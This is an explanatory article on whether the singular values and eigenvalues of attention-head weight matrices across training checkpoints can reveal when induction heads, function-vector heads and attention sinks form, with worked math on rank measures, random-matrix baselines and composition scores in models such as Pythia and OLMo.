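# Detecting the formation of induction heads and other circuits from weight spectra across training checkpoints

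## Attention heads, induction heads and training checkpoints

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its output depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out random. As training adjusts these weights, they come to implement mechanisms that researchers can identify and describe. One of the best studied is the induction head, a component that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

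Researchers normally find such mechanisms by running the model on chosen inputs and measuring the response. Fewer studies use the weights alone. These studies examine the spectrum of a weight matrix, meaning its singular values or eigenvalues, which summarise how the matrix stretches and turns the vectors it multiplies. If the spectrum of the right matrix changed recognisably when an induction head formed, anyone with a series of copies of the model saved during training could tell when the head formed without any test data.

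### The residual stream and a single head

A transformer converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running total, the token's original vector plus all the updates so far, the residual stream. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. A component reads from it by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writes to it by adding a result. The MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks inside each layer, process every position separately, and only attention heads carry information from one position to another.

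A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write xᵢ for the stream at the current position i. The head computes a query from xᵢ and a key from the stream at each position j up to and including i. The dot product of query and key is the attention score:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The right-hand side is a bilinear form, meaning that it takes two vectors, is linear in each, and returns one number. W_QK is the QK matrix, and it determines where the head attends. After dividing by a constant, the model applies a softmax function, which turns the scores for position i into positive attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds to the stream at position i:

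output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_OV, the OV matrix, determines what the head outputs when it attends to a token. Models don't multiply out these products when they run, because using the four thin factors takes far less compute, so analysts compute the products afterwards.

Doubling every query weight in a head and halving every key weight leaves all its attention scores unchanged. So does any invertible mixing of the head's internal dimensions, provided the keys undergo the compensating change. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) concludes that the raw entries of W_Q and W_K, unlike the product of the two matrices, are artefacts of an arbitrary choice. A study that tracked W_Q alone could therefore record a large spectral change in a head whose behaviour had not changed.

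The products also have low rank for their size. In Pythia-410M, a model used throughout this literature, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each head works in only 64. Each head's QK matrix therefore has more than a million entries but a rank of at most 64.

Pythia models use rotary embeddings, which rotate a quarter of the dimensions of each head's queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position. The attention score therefore also depends on how far apart two tokens are, and the plain product W_Qᵀ W_K gives the exact score only when both positions are the same (i = j). When Li removed the part of the computation that carries this rotational phase from one previous-token head in each of three rotary models, induction vanished in all three. That part can still be computed from the weights, but the plain QK matrix does not include it.

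### The induction circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. The head must do prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It must also copy, which means raising the probability of the token it attends to.

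A single head cannot do this in a standard transformer. It requires a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and the smallest such circuit has two heads in different layers. Suppose token A is at position 5, token B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20. The model should then predict B.

1. In the earlier layer, the QK matrix of a previous-token head gives position 6 a high score for position 5, because position 5 is one place back.
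2. The OV matrix of the previous-token head takes the vector for A at position 5 and adds a transformed copy to the stream at position 6. Position 6 now holds B plus a trace of the A before it.
3. In the later layer, the QK matrix of the induction head compares the A at position 20 with that trace at position 6. The two match, so position 20 attends to position 6.
4. The OV matrix of the induction head copies B from position 6 into the stream at position 20, and B becomes a more likely next token.

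A line of algebra shows why the induction head has to read what the previous-token head wrote. If the previous-token head attends entirely to position 5, the stream at position 6 is x₆ + W_OV x₅. Put this into the induction head's score and it splits in two:

x₂₀ᵀ W_QK x₆ + x₂₀ᵀ W_QK W_OV x₅

Here W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. The left-hand term compares A with B, which doesn't help find a repeat. The right-hand term compares A with A, and it exists only because of the previous-token head's earlier write. Without it, a head could at best match the current A to the A at position 5, and copying from there would predict A again. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output feeds another head's keys.

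Olsson and colleagues tested the account by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at each position with the key at the previous position, which provides the shift without a head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, began to benefit from earlier context in the way that normally only deeper models do.

The connection between previous-token heads and induction heads is also visible in the weights of fully trained models. Li measured how strongly the QK matrix of each of several induction heads overlapped with the OV matrix of every earlier head. In GPT-2 small, the known previous-token head ranked first out of 60 or 72 candidates for all three induction heads tested. The same happened in Pythia-410M, with up to 176 candidates. In the small transformer of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*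 (2025), a single diagonal or subdiagonal band visibly dominates each layer's weights.

An induction head's QK and OV matrices both matter for detecting its formation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training examples that promoted them, and a probe of the whole head worked better for this than a probe of prefix matching alone. A spectral study of QK matrices alone would likewise cover only half the mechanism.

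Designs other than the two-head circuit are also possible. After correcting a software error, Elhage and colleagues found that two induction heads in their two-layer model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different route, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends one place further along. This route needs position information in the residual stream, and rotary models do not put it there. The same behaviour can therefore come from different weights, and a signature worked out for one design may be absent from another.

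### What singular values measure

A matrix maps the set of all vectors of length one to an ellipsoid, possibly flattened in some directions, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. In two dimensions, a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5 turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse with half-axes of length 3 and 0.5. Every square matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, plus a reflection in some cases, and the singular values measure only the stretch.

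For a QK matrix with singular values σₖ, the attention score becomes a sum:

score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term in the singular value decomposition of a QK matrix pairs a query direction uₖ with a key direction vₖ, and σₖ scales the pair's contribution to the attention score. In an OV matrix, σₖ is the gain between a direction the head reads from and the direction it writes to. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the head acts mainly through those few pairs, whereas similar values mean its effect is spread over many. Effective rank summarizes this spread in one number, which means little without a null spectrum for comparison, the spectrum of random weights of the same shape.

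Singular values make it easier to compare a model across training checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, points out that representations at different checkpoints may occupy different coordinate systems, so a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at the next. Singular values avoid this problem because rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match, changes neither the model's behaviour nor its singular values.

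However, singular values carry no information about content. For example, a matrix that returns every vector unchanged and one that flips every vector's sign both have singular values all equal to one. As OV matrices, the first would roughly copy the attended token and the second would suppress it. Their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales directions that it maps onto themselves, do differ: they are +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Elhage and colleagues therefore used positive eigenvalues as their sign of copying, though they warn that these are strong evidence and not proof.

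### Checkpoints and the Pythia suite

At each step of training, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the error of its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in this process. For a long time, outside researchers had few checkpoints to work with. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared the available model families and counted one checkpoint per model for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo.

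The Pythia suite offers 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each size trained once on the Pile (a public collection of mostly English text) and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. The checkpoints include the random starting weights at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step to 143,000.

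Every step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so steps convert directly into amounts of text.

| Step | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion |

The conversion is wrong for some early work because a preliminary release, which the team replaced in March 2023, used batches of about 4 million tokens for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models.

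Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can be too sparse to show how a mechanism forms if it forms quickly. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found hints of induction in the public Pythia checkpoints but could not resolve the transition between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so it trained a new Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. The original suite also has only one run per size and dataset. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million and decided against it. A spectral event in one Pythia model could therefore be specific to that run unless it also appears in another.

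The other main test bed consists of far smaller networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. These networks often show grokking, a delayed form of generalisation in which accuracy on the training data saturates early, while accuracy on unseen data stays near chance for a long time and then climbs sharply. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions from such experiments transfer directly to large-scale pretraining.

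### Coincidence, precedence and specificity

Olsson and colleagues could score heads for induction because they already knew what induction looks like and could write a test for it. As Barez and colleagues note, such scores require naming the type of head in advance. A mechanism that nobody has described has no test, so it can form unnoticed. A data-free method, which uses weights alone, with no inputs, labels or gradients, can apply the same calculation to every head at every checkpoint. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, so two matrices per head over 154 checkpoints give 118,272 spectra, each with at most 64 nonzero singular values.

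The case for using weight spectra is weaker for induction heads, because the repeated-token test takes little compute and needs no real text. Induction heads are useful here mainly for calibration, since their circuit is known and they have a reliable behavioural score. If weight spectra cannot pick out this mechanism, there is little reason to trust them with an unknown one. Elhage and colleagues could recognise induction heads from the final weights of small attention-only models, but Olsson and colleagues used a behavioural definition for larger models because weight analysis becomes much harder once MLP blocks are present.

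Whether spectra can reveal a mechanism's formation involves three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The first, coincidence, is whether the spectrum changes during the formation window, the stretch of training in which the mechanism's behavioural score rises from near zero to near its plateau. Coincidence is the easiest to show, since a great deal changes early in training.

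Precedence refers to whether the spectral change comes before the behavioural change, and by how much. The spectral change could serve as a warning only if it came first, and with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a lead shorter than about 2 billion tokens can go undetected. The weights do not necessarily change before the behaviour does. Li followed Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M through 22 public checkpoints each and found that the characteristic eigenvalue pattern of previous-token heads emerged together with the behaviour.

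A spectral change is specific to induction heads if it reflects their formation rather than something broader happening at the same time. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their own evidence might not separate the two, because the period in which induction heads form might be when a model first learns to combine layers, which could produce other mechanisms as well. A spectral change caused by this broader development would coincide with induction heads, and might even precede them, without being a sign of induction in particular. Testing for this requires controls, such as heads in the same model that never become induction heads, or one-layer models, in which induction heads cannot form.

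## Measuring the spectrum of a head's weights

Most studies of weight spectra reduce a head's singular values to a single measure of how many directions the head effectively uses. Several such measures exist, and a head's rank can be rising according to one measure and falling according to another.

### Effective rank and its relatives

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, however small they are. Training almost never drives a singular value to exactly zero, so a head that works in 64 dimensions typically has rank 64 from the first checkpoint to the last. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure for signal processing that varies continuously. It turns the singular values into shares that sum to one, takes the entropy of the shares, and exponentiates:

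pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

effective rank = exp(H)

H is the spectral entropy. If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, its effective rank is exactly k. If one singular value is much larger than the others, the effective rank is close to 1. The effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, and multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant does not change it.

Other measures start from the squared singular values, λₖ = σₖ², with shares qₖ = λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ:

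squared-entropy rank = exp(−Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σₖ qₖ²

stable rank = Σₖ λₖ / λ₁ = 1 / q₁

Here λ₁ is the largest squared singular value. The names vary across the literature. For example, the blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* uses "spectral entropy" for the entropy of the squared singular values.

A paper could report the "rank" of a matrix with singular values 4, 1, 1 and 1 as 3.17, 1.84 or 1.19, depending on the definition. The singular values sum to 7, so their shares are 4/7 and three times 1/7, which gives an entropy of 1.154 and an effective rank of 3.17. Their squares sum to 19, so the largest share rises to 16/19, the entropy drops to 0.610 and the squared-entropy rank is 1.84. The stable rank is 19/16, or 1.19.

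| Measure | Singular values 4, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 4, 2, ½, ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 4 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 3.17 | 2.87 |
| Squared-entropy rank | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| Participation ratio | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| Stable rank | 1.19 | 1.28 |

The measures keep this order for every matrix: stable rank is never above the others, and effective rank is never below the three that use squares. But they can move in opposite directions during training. If training changed the first spectrum in the table into the second, the effective rank would fall because the two weakest directions had shrunk, and the stable rank would rise because the second-strongest direction had grown.

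This affects when an event appears to happen. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tracked both measures in small networks that learn modular addition. In one type of network, the stable rank of the first layer began to fall around step 12,600, when test accuracy reached 95%. The effective rank of the same matrix stayed within 1% of its maximum until about step 19,000.

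### Computing the spectrum from a small core

At least 960 of the 1,024 singular values of a QK matrix in Pythia-410M are zero, and a 64 × 64 matrix is enough to find the others:

1. Write the transposed query weights as W_Qᵀ = B₁T₁, where B₁ is 1,024 × 64 with perpendicular columns of length one, and T₁ is 64 × 64. Standard software does this with a QR factorisation.
2. Write W_Kᵀ = B₂T₂ in the same way.
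3. Multiply: W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K = B₁ (T₁T₂ᵀ) B₂ᵀ.

B₁ and B₂ place the result in the larger space without stretching it, so the core, T₁T₂ᵀ, has the same singular values as the QK matrix, without the surplus zeros. The computation needed for a singular value decomposition grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's size, so decomposing the core takes about 1/4,000 as much computation as decomposing the full matrix.

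Eigenvalues allow an even simpler shortcut, because the 64 × 64 matrix W_K W_Qᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_Qᵀ W_K. Swapping the order can change the singular values, however. For example, let A and B be 2 × 2 matrices that each have a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the top left corner of A and a 1 in the top right corner of B. Both AB and BA have only zero eigenvalues, but AB has singular values 1 and 0, while BA is the zero matrix. Elhage and colleagues had to correct a software error caused by such a swap. Their library reordered a product to save time when computing a norm that depends on singular values, which made one diagram of connections between heads wrong.

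### Why the product and not its factors

A change of basis between a head's queries and keys cancels out of the product. Let G be any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, and replace W_Q by GW_Q and W_K by (G⁻¹)ᵀW_K:

(GW_Q)ᵀ (G⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ Gᵀ (Gᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

The spectra of the factors can change a lot. Suppose a head has two dimensions and both singular values of each factor are 1. If G multiplies the first dimension by 10 and the second by 0.1, the effective rank of the query weights falls from 2 to 1.06, but every attention score stays the same. A suitable G can also give any query matrix of rank 64 an effective rank of exactly 64.

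The value and output weights have the same freedom, so *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) treats the two products as the quantities that belong to a head. In models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama 3, several heads share one key matrix. Each head still has its own QK product, but the products in a group share this factor, so their spectra are not independent measurements.

Rotary embeddings restrict the choice of G. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that most invertible changes of basis between queries and keys change the behaviour of a rotary model. G has to commute with the model's rotations, which act on pairs of dimensions. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that if G is a rotation, it can only rotate each pair separately. But G can also scale both dimensions of a pair equally, by a different amount for each pair, so the effective rank of a single factor remains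 arbitrary. In Pythia, three quarters of each head's dimensions are not rotated, and G can mix those freely.

Some studies of training nevertheless measure the factors separately. Mehendale and Chopra, whose main results concern the MLP and embedding matrices, also analysed the query, key, value and output weights, each as a single matrix containing all of a layer's heads. A change in the spectrum of such a matrix could come from one head, several heads, or a change of basis that does not affect the model's behaviour.

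### Normalisation, biases and position

Before a head reads the residual stream, most transformers apply layer normalisation. They subtract the mean of each vector's coordinates, divide by the standard deviation, multiply each coordinate by a learned gain and add a learned bias. The mean subtraction and the gains are fixed linear operations, so analysts can absorb them into the weights, a step known as folding. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains and C the matrix that subtracts the mean, the folded QK matrix is

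C Γ W_Qᵀ W_K Γ C

Some newer models, including Llama, skip the mean subtraction, so C drops out. Folding the gains into the weights matters because doubling one gain and halving the matching column of W_Q, W_K and W_V leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but changes the spectrum of the unfolded product. For the OV matrix, the gains enter only on the side that reads from the residual stream.

Analysts cannot fold the division by the standard deviation into the weights, since it depends on the input. The division scales a token's whole vector by one number, so it does not affect which of a head's directions are strongest. But Elhage and colleagues point out that it does affect comparisons between layers.

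Many models also add bias vectors b_Q and b_K to queries and keys. This produces an extra term in the attention score:

b_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

One bias term raises or lowers attention to token j regardless of the current token. The remaining bias terms are the same for all j, so the softmax cancels them. A head could therefore develop a strong preference for certain tokens without any change in its QK spectrum.

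The largest omission concerns position. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) writes the QK matrix of a rotary model as a family, W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K, where R(τ) is the rotation for two tokens a distance τ apart. The plain QK product is the member with τ = 0. For a given pair of token vectors, each rotated pair of dimensions t contributes

cos(τθₜ) aₜ + sin(τθₜ) bₜ

to the score, where θₜ is its rotation speed and aₜ and bₜ come from the weights and the two vectors. At τ = 0 the sine is zero, so the plain product contains only the aₜ terms. The bₜ terms make the score depend on the direction of the offset as well as its size.

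Li showed how much the plain QK product can leave out by training small rotary models with a penalty that forced that product to be symmetric. Previous-token heads still formed, after some delay, and their preference for the position one back looked the same as in unconstrained models. The information was in the bₜ terms, which the penalty did not affect. OV matrices have no such terms, because rotary embeddings act only on queries and keys.

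### The spectrum of a random head

An untrained head already has unequal singular values. For a large random matrix with k rows and d columns, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s, a classical result called the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the distribution of the squared singular values. The singular values themselves lie between

s√d (1 − √(k/d)) and s√d (1 + √(k/d))

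For one 64 × 1,024 query matrix, √(k/d) is 1/4, so they run from 0.75 to 1.25 in units of s√d.

A QK matrix is a product of two such matrices, and multiplying them spreads the values further. Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived the distribution for a product of any number of Gaussian matrices. With a single matrix, their equation reduces to Marchenko-Pastur. For a QK matrix it becomes a cubic:

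(M + 1)² (1 + M/r) = M z

Here r is k/d, and z is a squared singular value in units set by the variance of the entries. M is a function of z that encodes all the moments of the distribution. For Pythia-410M's dimensions, the cubic gives singular values between about 0.66 and 1.37 times their typical size. Using the single-matrix range of 0.75 to 1.25 instead would make the top few directions of a random head look learned. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* found the same discrepancy by simulating random heads with GPT-2's dimensions.

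Each measure of rank also has its own baseline under the null. A random QK matrix of this size has an effective rank of about 63, a squared-entropy rank of about 60, a participation ratio of about 57 and a stable rank of only about 35. Since noise alone produces a stable rank of 35, that value is not evidence that a head has stopped using half its dimensions. The formula assumes independent Gaussian weights, and researchers can check it for Pythia against the starting weights in the step-0 checkpoint.

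A departure from this null is evidence that a head has learned something, but it doesn't show what the head learned. A head that matches the null may still have learned something. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* reports that most heads in the trained GPT-2 have participation ratios close to the random prediction. Li compared GPT-2 small with a different null, which keeps each head's singular values and replaces its singular vectors with random ones. On measures that depend on how the query and key directions line up, 141 of the 144 heads differed from that null. Training had left clear structure in almost every head, mostly in the directions and much less in the singular values.

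### What one head's singular values cannot show

An induction head's keys must match what the previous-token head wrote. To tell whether they match, we need the singular vectors of the induction head's QK matrix, because its singular values don't contain this information. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares these vectors to pairs of keys and locks.

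The proof takes a few lines. Write the induction head's QK matrix as W_QK = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, with the singular values in Σ. Let P be any rotation of the residual stream. Then

W_QK P = UΣ(PᵀV)ᵀ

The columns of PᵀV are still orthonormal, so this is a singular value decomposition of W_QK P with the same Σ. Roy and Vetterli proved that effective rank is unchanged by this kind of transformation, and the same is true of every measure in the table above.

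Now choose P to break the circuit. In Pythia-410M, the previous-token head writes into at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream, and the induction head's keys ignore at least 960 of the 1,024. There is plenty of room for a rotation that turns everything the previous-token head writes into the ignored dimensions. With this P,

W_QK P W_OV = 0

where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head. The term that matched A with A has vanished from the attention score. One QK matrix supports induction through this circuit and the other cannot, yet their singular values are identical.

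P acts on only one matrix, unlike a rotation of the entire model, which is harmless. The argument also applies to the eigenvalues of a single QK matrix. PᵀW_QK P has the same eigenvalues and singular values as W_QK, but with the same P it also reads nothing from the previous-token head.

The proof does not rule out a correlation. A head's singular values might usually change as training aligns the head with an earlier one, and researchers could then learn to recognise the change. But they would have to establish this link by experiment, and it might not hold in a new model.

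### The composition score

To detect the connection from weights, a measure has to involve both heads. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for this purpose. For K-composition, it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared singular values. For queries, the later head's QK matrix is transposed, and for values its OV matrix takes the place of the QK matrix. The score is still a spectral measurement, but of a product that spans two heads.

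*Thoughts on Formalizing Composition*, a post on an online forum, expands the norm in terms of singular vectors. With the shares of squared singular values defined earlier, the result is

score² = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ q′ⱼ cos²θᵢⱼ

Each qᵢ is a direction the later head reads, each q′ⱼ is a direction the earlier head writes, and θᵢⱼ is the angle between them. The squared score is thus a weighted average of how well these directions line up, and the score lies between 0 and 1. The rotation P in the proof would reduce the score to zero.

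In practice, most scores are small. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/1,024, so unrelated heads score about 0.03 whatever their singular values. Elhage and colleagues subtract the score expected for random matrices of the same shapes. The maximum possible score depends on the spectra. Two heads that use the same 64-dimensional space, with equal weight on each direction, score only 0.125, while two heads that use a single shared direction score 1. The score can therefore rise during training because the heads become better aligned or because already aligned heads concentrate on fewer directions. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed dividing by the largest norm the product could have with the given singular values, so that a score of 1 is possible for any pair of spectra.

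Pythia-410M has 70,656 pairs of heads from different layers, so some unrelated pairs will score well by chance. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found the score too noisy in GPT-2 small to distinguish pairs known to interact from random pairs. They had more success after splitting each matrix into its singular components and scoring each one separately. One component of an inhibition head, which stops a later head from copying a repeated name, scored five standard deviations above the average component.

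The same method found no outstanding component between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2, even though Li's ranking by whole matrices put that pair first. A likely explanation is that an inhibition head needs only one or two directions to send a simple signal, such as which of two names to avoid, but a previous-token head needs many to pass on the identity of any token in the vocabulary. Together, those many directions can raise the score of the whole matrix without any one of them standing out.

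## When induction heads and other known mechanisms appear

Whether a change in a head's weights is early or late depends on when the head's behaviour changed. Researchers find that time by running each checkpoint on test sequences and scoring every head. Published formation times for induction heads differ by a factor of ten, partly because the models differ and partly because the studies define formation differently.

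### Scoring a head's behaviour

Olsson and colleagues score the two halves of their definition separately. For prefix matching, they generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and run the model on the result. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, from each token, to the tokens that followed the same token in earlier repeats. Many later studies use a simpler version, in which the model reads a random sequence of n tokens twice:

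prefix-matching score = (1/n) Σᵢ A(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. If n is 50, position 51 repeats the token at position 1, so an induction head should attend from position 51 to position 2. A perfect head scores 1.

The copying score is computed on a sequence of 25 random tokens. It compares how much a head's addition to the residual stream raises the model's output for the attended token with how much it raises the output for all tokens in the sequence. The score runs from −1, if the head raises the output only for other tokens, to +1, if it raises the output only for the attended token.

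A head can match prefixes without copying. One head in a 40-layer model, which helps with translation, scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Some heads in the largest models match prefixes well but have negative copying scores, so they are not induction heads. A study that tracks only prefix matching can therefore date only the attention half of the induction mechanism.

The in-context learning score describes the whole model:

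in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. Models predict better with more context, so the score is normally negative. A difference of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at position 500 as at position 50.

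The estimated date when induction heads form can depend on the score used to detect them. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a model's accuracy on repeated sequences rises slightly later than its best prefix-matching score. A weight signal that appears before the rise in accuracy might therefore appear at the same time as the attention pattern, not before it.

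### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, with one training run each. For their small models, which have one to six layers, they saved 200 snapshots about 50 million tokens apart. Their six full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and have only 14 or 15 snapshots each.

In every model with more than one layer, three changes occurred during the same stretch of training. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly. The in-context learning score grew in magnitude from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there, both in tiny models and in the 13-billion-parameter one. The loss curve also showed a bump where the loss briefly fell faster, the only place where the curve was not convex. The paper puts this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although its details on the small models give 1 to 3 billion.

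The timing is much less certain for the full-scale models. Their snapshots come at doubling step numbers, at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens for most of the models, so only one falls inside the window. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that coincident timing is weaker evidence at this resolution.

One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump in the loss curve and gained little from long contexts, although they had the same training data and schedule. They are an imperfect control for a spectral signal because they also lack every other mechanism that needs two layers.

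The "smeared key" experiment, in which each head can mix the keys of neighbouring positions, gives a better test. The modified key is

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. Besides bringing the transition to one-layer models, this change made it come earlier in two-layer models than in their unmodified controls. Induction and the gain in in-context learning moved together, so they do not coincide merely because both happen at a fixed point in training.

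A weight signal for induction should shift in the same way. But a composition score would not detect induction in the one-layer smeared model, because that model has induction without a previous-token head.

### What the loss bump can identify

A bump in the loss shows that a model's predictions improved on many tokens at once. To see which tokens, Olsson and colleagues compared a model before and after the bump on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. The later model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

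*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also tested the effect of removing attention heads one at a time. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. The paper did not run this test on the full-scale models, where the link between the bump in the training loss and induction rests mainly on timing.

The bump cannot show which heads changed or that induction was the only mechanism to form. A loss curve can also change shape without a mechanism forming. For example, a scheduled cut in weight decay (a training setting that shrinks the weights) left a small kink in the small models' curves at about 5 billion tokens.

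A mechanism can also form without an abrupt change. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that map a token to the next one in an ordered series, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". These heads exist in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but Gould and colleagues saw no consistent abrupt transition when the heads formed, so someone watching only for bumps would miss them.

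Olsson's in-context learning score measures the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, but "in-context learning" often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models. They studied induction heads and function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing function-vector heads hurt accuracy on the tasks about as little as disabling random heads, whereas disabling function-vector heads hurt it a lot. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected the loss difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed with size. A jump in Olsson's score is thus evidence that a model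 has started to use long contexts, but much weaker evidence that it can learn tasks from examples.

### Dates for induction, function vectors and attention sinks

In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Induction scores rise sharply and then level off, while function-vector scores climb slowly until the end of training, so the formation of function-vector heads has a start but no clear end. Both step numbers are approximate because the study used only eight checkpoints per model.

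*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B with two models from the OLMo family. OLMo 1B is a standard transformer, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Pythia was trained on the Pile and, according to Xu, the other two were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text. Xu counts a head as an induction head if it attends to the correct token at least 50 times as much as to a typical other position.

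By this standard, Pythia 1B had at least three induction heads by 6 billion tokens, OLMoE by 20 billion and OLMo by 23 billion. These are the first checkpoints where the heads passed the test, so they could have formed well before. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is the earliest public checkpoint. For Pythia, the previous checkpoint in the main series was at 1.1 billion tokens, and a separate calibration at step 1,000 already found a head with a ratio of 125. Xu's later date for Pythia is therefore compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's.

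Xu also dated attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of what it is. Sinks made up half of all heads by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, 11 and 21 times the token counts at which induction heads appeared. Because of the gaps between checkpoints, the true ratio for OLMo could be anywhere from about 5 to 26, but even at the low end, induction heads appeared before sinks made up half of all heads. In Pythia, a tenth of the heads were already sinks at the checkpoint where the induction heads first passed the test.

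| Mechanism | Model | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Small models with 2 to 6 layers | 1–3 billion |
| Induction heads | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | about 2 billion |
| At least three induction heads | Pythia 1B | 1.1–6.3 billion |
| At least three induction heads | OLMo 1B | 10–23 billion |
| At least three induction heads | OLMoE | 20 billion or earlier |
| Function-vector heads | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | from about 34 billion |
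| Half of all heads are sinks | Pythia 1B | 80–300 billion |
| Half of all heads are sinks | OLMo 1B | 117–264 billion |
| Half of all heads are sinks | OLMoE | 104–419 billion |

The difference between Pythia and OLMo can't be attributed to the training text alone, because the models also differ in architecture and each had only one training run. The timing of previous-token heads is harder to determine. Xu records when a model has 30 of them, which in OLMo happens at 117 billion tokens, long after induction. But an induction circuit needs only one, so this milestone is weak evidence of when the first useful one appeared.

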